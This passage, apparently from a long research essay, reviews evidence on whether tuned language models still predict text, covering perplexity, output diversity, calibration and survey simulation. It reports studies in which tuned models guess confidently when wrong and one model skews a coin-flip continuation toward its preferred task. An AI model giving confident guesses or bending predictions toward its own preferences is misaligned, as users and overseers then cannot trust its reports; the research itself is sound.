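It is more natural to allow predictions about cases that don't exist. An insurer's formula might give a 58-year-old trapeze artist from Hull a 2% chance of dying within a year, even if no such person exists. People would still call this a prediction, because the insurer can test the formula on real customers and correct it when it is wrong. Researchers can likewise test a base model on real documents it hasn't seen, and the letter to the moon is an unusual new case for that model.

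A tuned model can pass this kind of test if there are real cases where a mismatch would count against it. For a model trained on example answers, the contractors' answers are such cases. Raters' choices could be such cases for a policy trained with β = 1 from a uniform starting distribution, but not for one trained with β = 0.1. The lack of an outcome for a particular poem therefore matters much less than it first seems to.

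### Reinforcement learning on real text

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that splits text from sources such as Wikipedia into sentences. In one task, the model gets the beginning of a text, reasons step by step, and then predicts the next sentence. In another, it fills in a missing sentence using the text on both sides. A second model compares the result with the real text and gives a reward of 1 if the meaning matches and 0 if it doesn't. The training uses a standard policy-gradient algorithm with eight attempts at each prompt and no KL penalty.

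By the tests in this section, the model is learning to predict. The outcome is a sentence that someone really wrote, and if the model's sentence means something else, the model has made a mistake. But the model is also a policy whose reward comes from a judge. The judging was rather strict at first because the model's predictions sometimes ran to several sentences, so Li and colleagues showed the judge more of the real text and asked whether the prediction matched the beginning of that text.

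The training also improved results on other tasks. Li and colleagues started with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, already trained on example answers. Its score rose from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. These scores show that the method is useful, but they don't measure how well the model predicts text.

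The method also trains a different kind of prediction than log loss does. Suppose that after a certain opening, the train is late in 40% of stories, on time in 35% and cancelled in 25%. A model that always writes that the train is late gets an average reward of 0.40. A model that writes each ending as often as it occurs gets 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 0.35. So this reward, like the reward for correct answers, favours a single best guess over a set of accurate probabilities. Shannon's subjects also made best guesses when they named one letter at a time, and nobody would deny that they were predicting. But the original document contains nothing for the model's reasoning before the guess to match, so the last sentence of an output can be a prediction even if the reasoning before it is not.

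### What the training was for

What the training selected for might settle the question if the form of the training doesn't. Many philosophers appeal to an internal state's history to explain how it can be mistaken. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) gives the standard example of a frog that shoots out its tongue at a speck of dirt. The frog's visual system has the function of catching flies because it evolved to do so, and the frog has therefore misrepresented the dirt as a fly. Learning can also give a system a function, so the idea may apply to language models.

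Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two levels of function in a language model. Its *proximate* function is next-token prediction, at which it fails if it doesn't predict the right tokens reliably enough. Its *ultimate* functions are the broader goals it serves by predicting tokens. They argue that RLHF can add an ultimate function that concerns the world, because raters are often told to prefer truthful answers. After such training, a model that gives a false answer fails at one of its own functions. It has that function however often it fails, just as an animal that flees from many harmless shadows still has the function of detecting predators.

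On this account, tuning gives a model more to be right or wrong about. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that an untuned model can already be wrong about the world in some cases, such as when it is prompted with examples to give the values of real colours. Training for truthfulness extends this to factual answers more generally. Other philosophers have also doubted that training on text is enough by itself. As Grindrod reports, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting missing words is a task purely within language, though he has since modified his position. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that the outputs of models with no fine-tuning lack descriptive functions, while those of models tuned for correctness may have them. They still don't think such models can make assertions, because the people who talk to a model cannot sanction it for getting things wrong.

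Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure like RLHF determined whether a model has meaningful states. Training on text made the models impressive, and GPT-3 surpassed earlier fine-tuned models on many tasks before anyone had fine-tuned it. The objection is weaker now that developers spend much more on later training. It also matters less to whether a model is a "predictor" than to whether its states have meaning, because a short stage of training can change what counts as an error without adding much ability.

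A more serious difficulty is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them think a country still has its previous president, the out-of-date answer gets the higher score. Training then selects for answers that seem true to raters, so it is hard to say whether the model's function is to be correct or to seem correct. Philosophers have long had the same trouble deciding whether the function of a frog's tongue is to catch flies or just to hit small dark moving things, since it would have caught as many flies either way.

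It is also doubtful that next-token prediction remains the proximate function of every tuned model. Penguins' wings descend from wings that evolved for flight, but a penguin's inability to fly is not a malfunction, because selection has long favoured wings that are good for swimming. If later training rewards only good answers, a model's probabilities for those answers may have changed function in the same way. Its probabilities for other text can keep their old function, though. InstructGPT's training continued to include ordinary text during reinforcement learning, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests mixing the two kinds of training, or using a KL penalty, to keep a model capable of the general prediction task. On this view, InstructGPT's probabilities for the text of a newspaper article would still be predictions, even if its probabilities for its own answers no longer are.

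## How well tuned models predict text, and how varied their answers are

Researchers can measure how well a tuned model's probabilities fit human-written text, whatever function those probabilities now have. They compute the model's perplexity on a document and compare it with the base model's.

### Perplexity before and after tuning

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared open base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions tuned on human preferences. The comparison covered nine collections of text: Wikipedia, general web pages, scientific papers, newer papers and BBC stories published after the models came out, a set of instructions with answers, and three sets of chat conversations. The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine, even the chat conversations.

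RLHF does not reward a model for predicting encyclopaedia articles, so it isn't surprising that tuning makes it worse at this. The chat result is more informative because, on the conditioning view, a tuned model should predict approved answers better than its base model does. However, the chat collections test this only roughly, because people and other models wrote them, whereas the view concerns which of the base model's own answers people would approve of.

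Li and colleagues then gave the base and tuned models the same extra training on text from the sources used in the tests. The tuned models still did worse than the base models. Li and colleagues conclude that the lost ability is not trivial to recover, but they leave open whether the network still contains it.

Higher perplexity can also come from overconfidence alone. Suppose three words could end a passage, and people choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model that matches these shares has a perplexity of 2.8. Raising each probability to the sixth power and rescaling the results to add up to one changes them to about 95%, 4.4% and 0.4%, and the perplexity rises to 7.9. But the words are still ranked correctly, and anyone who knew about the sixth power could undo the change exactly.

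A version of Shannon's guessing game tests the order by itself. The model ranks candidates for the last word of a story passage, and its score is the number of wrong words it ranks above the right one. Li and colleagues report these results for Llama 2:

| Model size | Exact matches, base | Exact matches, tuned | Average wrong guesses, base | Average wrong guesses, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 68.4% | 56.7% | 7.6 | 10.0 |
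| 70 billion parameters | 67.6% | 66.5% | 6.2 | 8.6 |

Tuning sharpened the probabilities and also made the ranking of possible next words less accurate. In the larger model, the top choice was right almost as often as before, and most of the loss in accuracy was further down the ranking. This fits the policy view fairly well, since a policy needs good first choices and gains little from ranking words it will never write.

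### Predicting what people choose

Language models can also predict people's decisions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their tuned versions predicted more than 10,000 decisions people made in games. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining and negotiation, the base models beat their tuned versions by nearly ten to one. But the tuned models did better on one-shot textbook games, on choices between lotteries, and even on the first round of the longer games.

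Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning pushes a model towards the choices that theory recommends. People often make those choices when they play a game once, but over several rounds they also return favours and retaliate.

This is the most direct evidence here on whether tuned models predict people, and it doesn't fully support either side. Tuning made the models better predictors in some settings, so it is too strong to say that a tuned model no longer predicts human behaviour at all. But the tuned models may have done well on one-shot games just because both they and people play sensibly, as a strong chess program would predict many of a grandmaster's moves because both play good moves. The longer games are a better test because sensible play and human play differ there.

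### What tuned models write

Li and colleagues also found that when a tuned model was continuing its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models the figure was well below 0.7, whether they were continuing their own text or a person's. On human text, however, tuned models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than base models did.

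The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts to see how this confidence affects whole answers. One prompt was a request for the main differences between the programming languages Python and JavaScript. They used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With the total set to 0.9, 81% of the four-token strings in the 70-billion-parameter base model's answers were unique, compared with 44% in the tuned model's.

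The researchers then lowered the base model's total to 0.7, which reduced its figure to 49%. The two models' answers were now similarly varied by this measure, but they still differed in structure. On average, the most common ten-token string for a prompt appeared in 60% of the tuned model's answers, nearly twice the share for the base model. An average of a quarter of the tuned model's answers to a prompt shared a 25-token string, which is about the length of a sentence.

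Li and colleagues compared answers with software that biologists use to line up DNA sequences. Many of the tuned model's answers contained the same passages, which the researchers call "anchor spans", in the same order, with more varied text in between. These answers overlapped most near the beginning and end, and the base model's answers had no such structure.

A tuned model is therefore an excellent predictor of its own text, but a model can achieve that just by repeating itself. A result from Li and colleagues gives the conditioning view more support. They trained a simple classifier to guess later tokens from a network's internal activity. The base model's activity was more useful for guessing the tuned model's text than the tuned model's activity was for guessing the base model's. This would be expected if the tuned model mostly writes things the base model might also have written.

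### Whether the trade-off is fundamental

Li and colleagues argue that a model that acts must be able to predict its own later text. A prompt leaves most choices open, and a base model makes each one by random sampling. A bad choice affects all the later text, because the model continues the mistake. If each token has a 1% chance of being a serious error, a 300-token answer has about a 5% chance of containing no serious errors. A model can improve its chances by steering towards passages it can reliably continue, which would explain the anchor spans.

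A good predictor of documents, by contrast, has to preserve the real uncertainty about what people will write next. Li and colleagues conclude that a model of fixed capacity must trade skill at prediction against skill at action, and they expect this to remain true as tuning methods improve. They suggest building systems that use a base model for prediction and a tuned model for action.

The argument explains why a tuned model gives less varied answers, but not why it should become worse at predicting a newspaper article. A network could keep its uncertainty when reading other people's text and reduce it when writing its own. The measurements show that tuned models already partly do this.

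The claim about capacity is also hard to assess from two model sizes. In the guessing game, the gap in exact matches shrank from 11.7 percentage points to 1.1 as the model grew tenfold, which suggests that capacity matters, but the gap in wrong guesses stayed at about 2.4 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and tuning methods, and that they lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds. Their results show a real loss in the models of that time, but they don't justify calling it "fundamental".

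### Random numbers, games and poems

A model can give varied answers and still predict people badly. If 60% of people prefer the window seat, a model that says "window" half the time gives more varied answers than the public does, but it gets the proportion wrong. Measuring how varied a model's answers are therefore gives indirect evidence about how well it predicts.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared base Llama 3.1 models of two sizes with four tuned versions of each on tasks that reward unpredictability. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models came much closer to choosing each number equally often, while the tuned models strongly favoured 7. Meta's own tuned version gave 7 most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing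 tendency.

In principle, 7 and 3 are equally good answers to this request, so under Korbak's formula, tuning should have preserved the ratio between them, but the ratio changed greatly. Either the training favoured 7 slightly and a weak penalty magnified the preference, or these models are not the conditional predictors the formula describes. West and Potts did not measure the rewards, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is correct.

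People also choose 7 too often when they try to be random, so a perfect predictor of their answers would not pick every number equally often, and a tuned model may be closer to what a person would say. The same goes for sequences. A fair process that picks ten numbers from 0 to 10 usually produces about three repeats, and produces none about once in 650 attempts. The base models most often gave three repeats, while the tuned models most often gave none, in line with the common human belief that repeats don't look random.

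West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and chose the move most likely to win. The larger base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's tuned version won 17% and lost 67%. In hide and seek, a player who chose among the hiding places at random would escape 86% of the time. The larger base model escaped 76% of the time, and Meta's tuned version escaped 31%.

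The best policy in these games is to be unpredictable, so the tuned models' predictability was not a sign of good play, even though the policy view describes them as policies. It looks more like a result of training on requests where one good answer is enough.

The poetry test bears more directly on human approval. People compared four-line poems by the larger base model and two tuned versions. The base model's poems won all four contests on originality but none on pleasantness. General preference rankings had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness rankings and −0.08 with originality rankings. If raters in preference training have similar tastes, a model conditioned on their approval should write pleasant and rather unoriginal poems, so this result fits the conditioning view as well as the policy view.

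### The same metaphor from many models

Different tuned models can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users. They sampled 50 answers per request from each model and used another network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two embeddings have a similarity close to 1 when they point in almost the same direction. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced an identical motto for a social media page about success.

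In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 1,250 answers. They described two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers contained several metaphors. They describe this as one dominant idea with a long tail of rarer ones. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so this result overstates how similar answers are in general.

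Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of answers to the same request with that of answers to *different* requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues had cautioned that this was not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8 under one sampling method, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

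Neither team compared the models with people. The river has been a common metaphor for time since antiquity, and if 80% of people also chose it, the models would be good predictors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The teams also didn't compare tuned models with their base models, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from the original training text, tuning or something else. These results are strong evidence that chatbots repeat themselves, but they don't support any of the three positions over the others.

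### Where the variety goes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, "Think" and "Instruct", through training on example answers, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Think model kept only 36% of the base model's variety after training on example answers. The Instruct line lost the most variety during preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning then made the Think model's answers more varied on most tasks, but on the school problems it reduced the Instruct line's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

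A third line of models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It kept at least 71% of the base model's variety on every task, with a median of 94%. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning is always the cause when a model loses variety. A model that perfectly predicts a set of similar examples will give similar answers, so the Think model may have lost variety by learning to predict a narrower body of text, which is consistent with the conditioning view.

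Other results suggest the opposite. In West and Potts's experiments, the version trained only on example answers was the least biased of the tuned models when choosing a single random number, and it came second to the base model in three of the four game comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a finding by Kirk and colleagues that RLHF reduces variety compared with training on examples. How much each stage of training reduces variety seems to depend on the examples, the rewards and the task, so a repetitive answer doesn't show which kind of training produced it.

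### Whether the variety is lost or hidden

If tuning only hides other answers, a different prompt might bring them back. Verbalized sampling, a method from 2025, prompts the model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Requesting five jokes makes the model produce some besides the most typical one, which it tends to give when asked for only one.

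*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes the original loss of variety to "typicality bias", a tendency among raters to prefer familiar text. Korbak's formula shows how a slight bias could have a large effect. Suppose that an answer's reward includes a bonus of ε log π₀(y), so that likelier answers score higher. If they are otherwise equally good, the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(ε log π₀(y) / β) = π₀(y)^(1 + ε/β).

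With ε = 0.1, raters would choose an answer over one that is ten times less likely only about 56% of the time. But with β = 0.02 the exponent is 6, which turns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% into 95%, 4.4% and 0.4%, as in the earlier example about last words. In this idealised case, taking the sixth root of each new probability and rescaling would restore the original ones.

Prompting brings back many answers, but asking for probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers to a question. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and a version that also asked for probabilities reached 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the plain request reached 92.4% and the version with probabilities reached 93.8%. In either case, the models could produce many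 answers that they would rarely give when asked for just one.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor. In one version they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another they told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. The embeddings of the answers became much more spread out. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and chance could easily explain the rise. Some of the extra variety may therefore be in the wording rather than the ideas.

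These methods show that tuned models can still produce unusual answers. They are weaker evidence that a hidden predictor survives, because asking for something startling changes the request. Both a predictor and a policy would respond to the new request with startling text, the predictor because such text usually follows such requests and the policy because it earns a high reward.

Some developers try to preserve variety during tuning instead. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces special tokens for different modes, so that changing the token can change the kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also makes the variety of answers controllable, and reports that this prevents the collapse in variety that occurs when standard training on examples is followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. If such methods work widely, tuning does not have to narrow a model's answers. But they aim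 for useful alternatives, and a model could give forty good answers equally often without matching how often people give any of them.

Prompting can also make a base model resemble a tuned one. Li and colleagues cite work by Lake and colleagues in which prompts reproduced some but not all of the effect of tuning. The part that a prompt can reproduce is good evidence for the conditioning view, since a prompt only conditions the base model. The rest could come from a condition that is hard to express in a prompt, or from changes other than conditioning.

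### Text outside the chat format

Developers tune chatbots almost entirely on dialogues with a user, so Marks and colleagues tested how a tuned model responds to text without the usual markers for the two speakers. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without those markers. It wrote a closing quotation mark and several lines of technical settings instead of a poem, as if the request were text stored in a programmer's notebook file. A base model might well do the same, because such files contain sentences like this one.

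When a user's whole chat message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 continued with computer code. Programmers use that expression as a placeholder, so the model seems to have treated the conversation as part of a program.

These examples favour the view that the tuned network is still a predictor, with the Assistant as one of the things it predicts. They also make it less plausible that the network pursues a goal of its own regardless of the text it receives. The evidence is informal, though. Marks and colleagues say that such completions resemble a base model's "in our experience" and give one example, the poem request. They don't report perplexities, and a continuation can look natural even if the model's probabilities have become less accurate. Their observation is therefore compatible with the higher perplexity that Li and colleagues measured in older models.

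There are also clear exceptions. In the coin-flip experiment, the user's message said that heads would lead to a probability puzzle and tails to a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it gave heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently favoured the outcome leading to the Assistant's preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about half the probability. When Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject.

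Like the coin flips, this counts against the view that the tuned network is purely a predictor, because ordinary lists of instructions rarely stop after the first item.

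## Whether the models' probabilities still match how often things happen

Perplexity compares a model's probabilities with text, but researchers can also compare them with facts. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Similarly, a model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

To measure this, researchers group answers by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

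| Average confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and has 60% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence gives no hint of which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

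### What counts as a model's confidence

A model's "confidence" can mean three different numbers. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. After the words "The capital is", the network might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.97. If the user asks how sure it is, the model might write "about 80%". If the software draws 50 separate answers, 43 of them (86%) might name Canberra.

The token probability matches the share of samples that give that answer when the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, because the software samples from those probabilities. The two can differ when the model writes a sentence or some reasoning first. Once a model has reasoned its way to "Canberra", it will almost certainly repeat the word as its final answer. A probability of 0.99 is then a good prediction of the next token, but it may be a poor estimate of the chance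 that the answer is right.

A language model generates a stated confidence, such as "about 80%", the same way it generates any other text. Nothing in that process makes the words match any of the model's probabilities, so its stated confidence can be well calibrated when its probabilities are badly calibrated, or the reverse.

### From GPT-4 to recent models

The best-known early result is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before post-training, the token probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct. The match was worse after post-training.

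*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites this result for the general claim that tuning harms calibration even when accuracy improves, but the result covers only one model and one kind of question.

Token probabilities from later OpenAI models also look overconfident. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o returned a probability of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of questions and GPT-4o mini on 45.7%. After a statistical correction, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 0.048 on any test. The correction makes the probabilities match accuracy on average, but if two answers both have a raw probability of 1.0, a correction based on that number alone gives them the same new probability, even if one is much more likely to be wrong.

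*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who gave it, so this confidence can't be purely an estimate of correctness. It could still be a reasonable prediction of dialogue, since people tend to stand by what they have said.

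Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) reported the broadest recent test in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question from a model and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The model's confidence was the share of samples in the largest group. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

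Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version trained only on example answers was still fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained with direct preference optimisation was much worse.

Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, but they became underconfident instead of overconfident. Confidence was measured as the share of attempts that reached the most common answer, so 30 out of 50 counted as 60%, yet the most common answer was almost always right. Poor calibration is not a reliable sign that a model has stopped being a predictor, because it also appears in models trained only to predict text.

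### Why training on text produces calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict tokens should also have the right amount of confidence in whole answers, because otherwise a simple adjustment to its probabilities would reduce its loss. For example, on a certain kind of question, a model might give its most probable answer a 70% probability but be right only 60% of the time. If we count only whether that answer is right, lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Training on text adjusts the model to reduce log loss, so it should make such an easy improvement.

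In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a similar argument about text in general. Suppose the texts to which a model assigns more than some fixed probability make up 50% of what it writes but only 40% of the training data. If we multiply the probability of each of these texts by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one, the slope of the average log loss at s = 1 is the difference between the two shares, 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Making s slightly smaller would therefore lower the loss, and the slope is zero only when the shares match.

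However, calibration requires that, before it starts to answer, the network has some internal estimate of how likely it is to give a particular answer. To lower the probability of every way of saying "Paris", for example, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a base model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated. In step-by-step reasoning, a model usually can't predict its answer until it has done the working, which would explain why calibration fails there.

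The argument also depends on log loss, so it covers training on example answers. It doesn't cover direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, because neither penalises a model for giving an answer more probability than its accuracy warrants. Nakkiran and colleagues say only that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, so a model could still be calibrated.

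Being calibrated to text can also cause factual errors. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A system could avoid all such errors by looking up a fixed list of facts and otherwise replying "I don't know". But it would give that reply far more often than the reply appears in the training text, so it would be badly calibrated in this sense. Developers who train a model to admit ignorance want it to depart from the frequencies in its data, so part of the lost match with text may be an improvement.

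### Why tuned models still guess

Tuned models should output "I don't know" more often than they do. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. None of the answers expressed doubt, so the model's uncertainty was visible only when the answers were compared.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' guessing to the way developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

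Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then average

0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2

points by answering, so it should abstain. With t = 0.5 the deduction is one point, and the same model would gain 0.4 points on average by answering. The best strategy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above t.

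This explains why a model guesses instead of abstaining, but it doesn't fully explain the overconfidence in repeated samples, because a model could guess and still vary its guesses in line with its uncertainty. A reward for right answers discourages that variation, since it favours giving the most likely answer every time. Confidence measured by repeated samples is then 100%, so if the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30.

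### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward depends on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer followed by its confidence q, and rewarded it with

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 when the model states 70% and 0.40 when it states 100%.

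Under this rule, a model that states its confidence accurately gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a probability p of being right gets p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, gets zero. If log loss replaced the Brier score, the certainly wrong answer would sometimes get the higher reward. It would still get zero, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

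Damani and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions. The calibration errors are for stated confidence:

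| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In similar experiments on mathematics, adding the Brier score to the reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

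The base model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, although base models are well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by sampling answers repeatedly. On HotpotQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the calibration error, but only because accuracy rose. The resulting model was wrong 37% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same error rate would get these figures by claiming to be certain of every answer.

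Its token probabilities were nearly as overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for the confidence stated by the model trained with the Brier score. Although the probabilities had become much too high, they still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the overconfident model had kept some information about its own reliability.

Later work has found limits to this approach. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after training with a scoring rule, stated confidence still clusters at the same few values for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from the confidence values it writes during training. A model that writes only 90%, 95% or 100% therefore can't learn that 60% would have scored better.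 *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* avoids this problem by reading confidence directly from the network instead of from its text. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score and also uses the confidence that the model states about its reasoning.

By the standard of being open to correction, a confidence figure trained in this way is fully a prediction, because it concerns a definite fact and training lowers the reward when the figure doesn't match that fact. But the prediction is in the text the model writes, not in the probabilities the network gives to tokens. The network may give the token "70" a probability of almost 1, which is not an estimate that anything will happen 70% of the time.

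### Reproducing the spread of people's opinions

When researchers use models to imitate survey respondents, the same difference appears between what a model writes and how often it writes it. Researchers usually describe an imaginary person in the prompt, have the model answer as that person, and repeat this for many imaginary people. This method assumes that each answer is a random draw from the answers that people who fit the description would give.

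Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They gave GPT-4o 100 descriptions of people by race, sex, age, education, income and political party. They compared its answers with the real ones using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares each answer received. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If 60% of people prefer the window seat and a model's answer is always "window", the distance is 0.4.

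The average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the real ones was 0.46. In a smaller test with 50 repetitions, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. Choosing descriptions to match the actual respondents to each question did not help. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o directly what share of people would choose each option, the distance fell to 0.22.

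The information is in the text the model writes and not in its probabilities, as with a model that always replies that about 60% of people prefer the window. GPT-4o may have partly recalled the survey results, since Pew publishes them. Even then, the main contrast would hold, because the same knowledge did not produce realistic answers one at a time.

Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned models only on artificial tasks, in which the prompt specified a distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. With tuning, the average distance from the specified distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for a Llama model, from 0.20 to 0.45 for a Mistral model and from 0.20 to 0.54 for a Qwen model. OLMo 2's developers released a version from every stage of training, and the distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after direct preference optimisation and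 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training on computer code, without instructions, did not worsen a Qwen base model's results.

The harm from training on example answers seems to conflict with the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that such training largely preserves calibration, but the two tests measure different things. A model should be confident about the capital of Australia if it is usually right, whereas a model asked to answer A 70% of the time must vary its answers even when nothing is uncertain. Example answers usually show one good reply to each request, so a model could learn from them to settle on one reply without becoming overconfident about facts.

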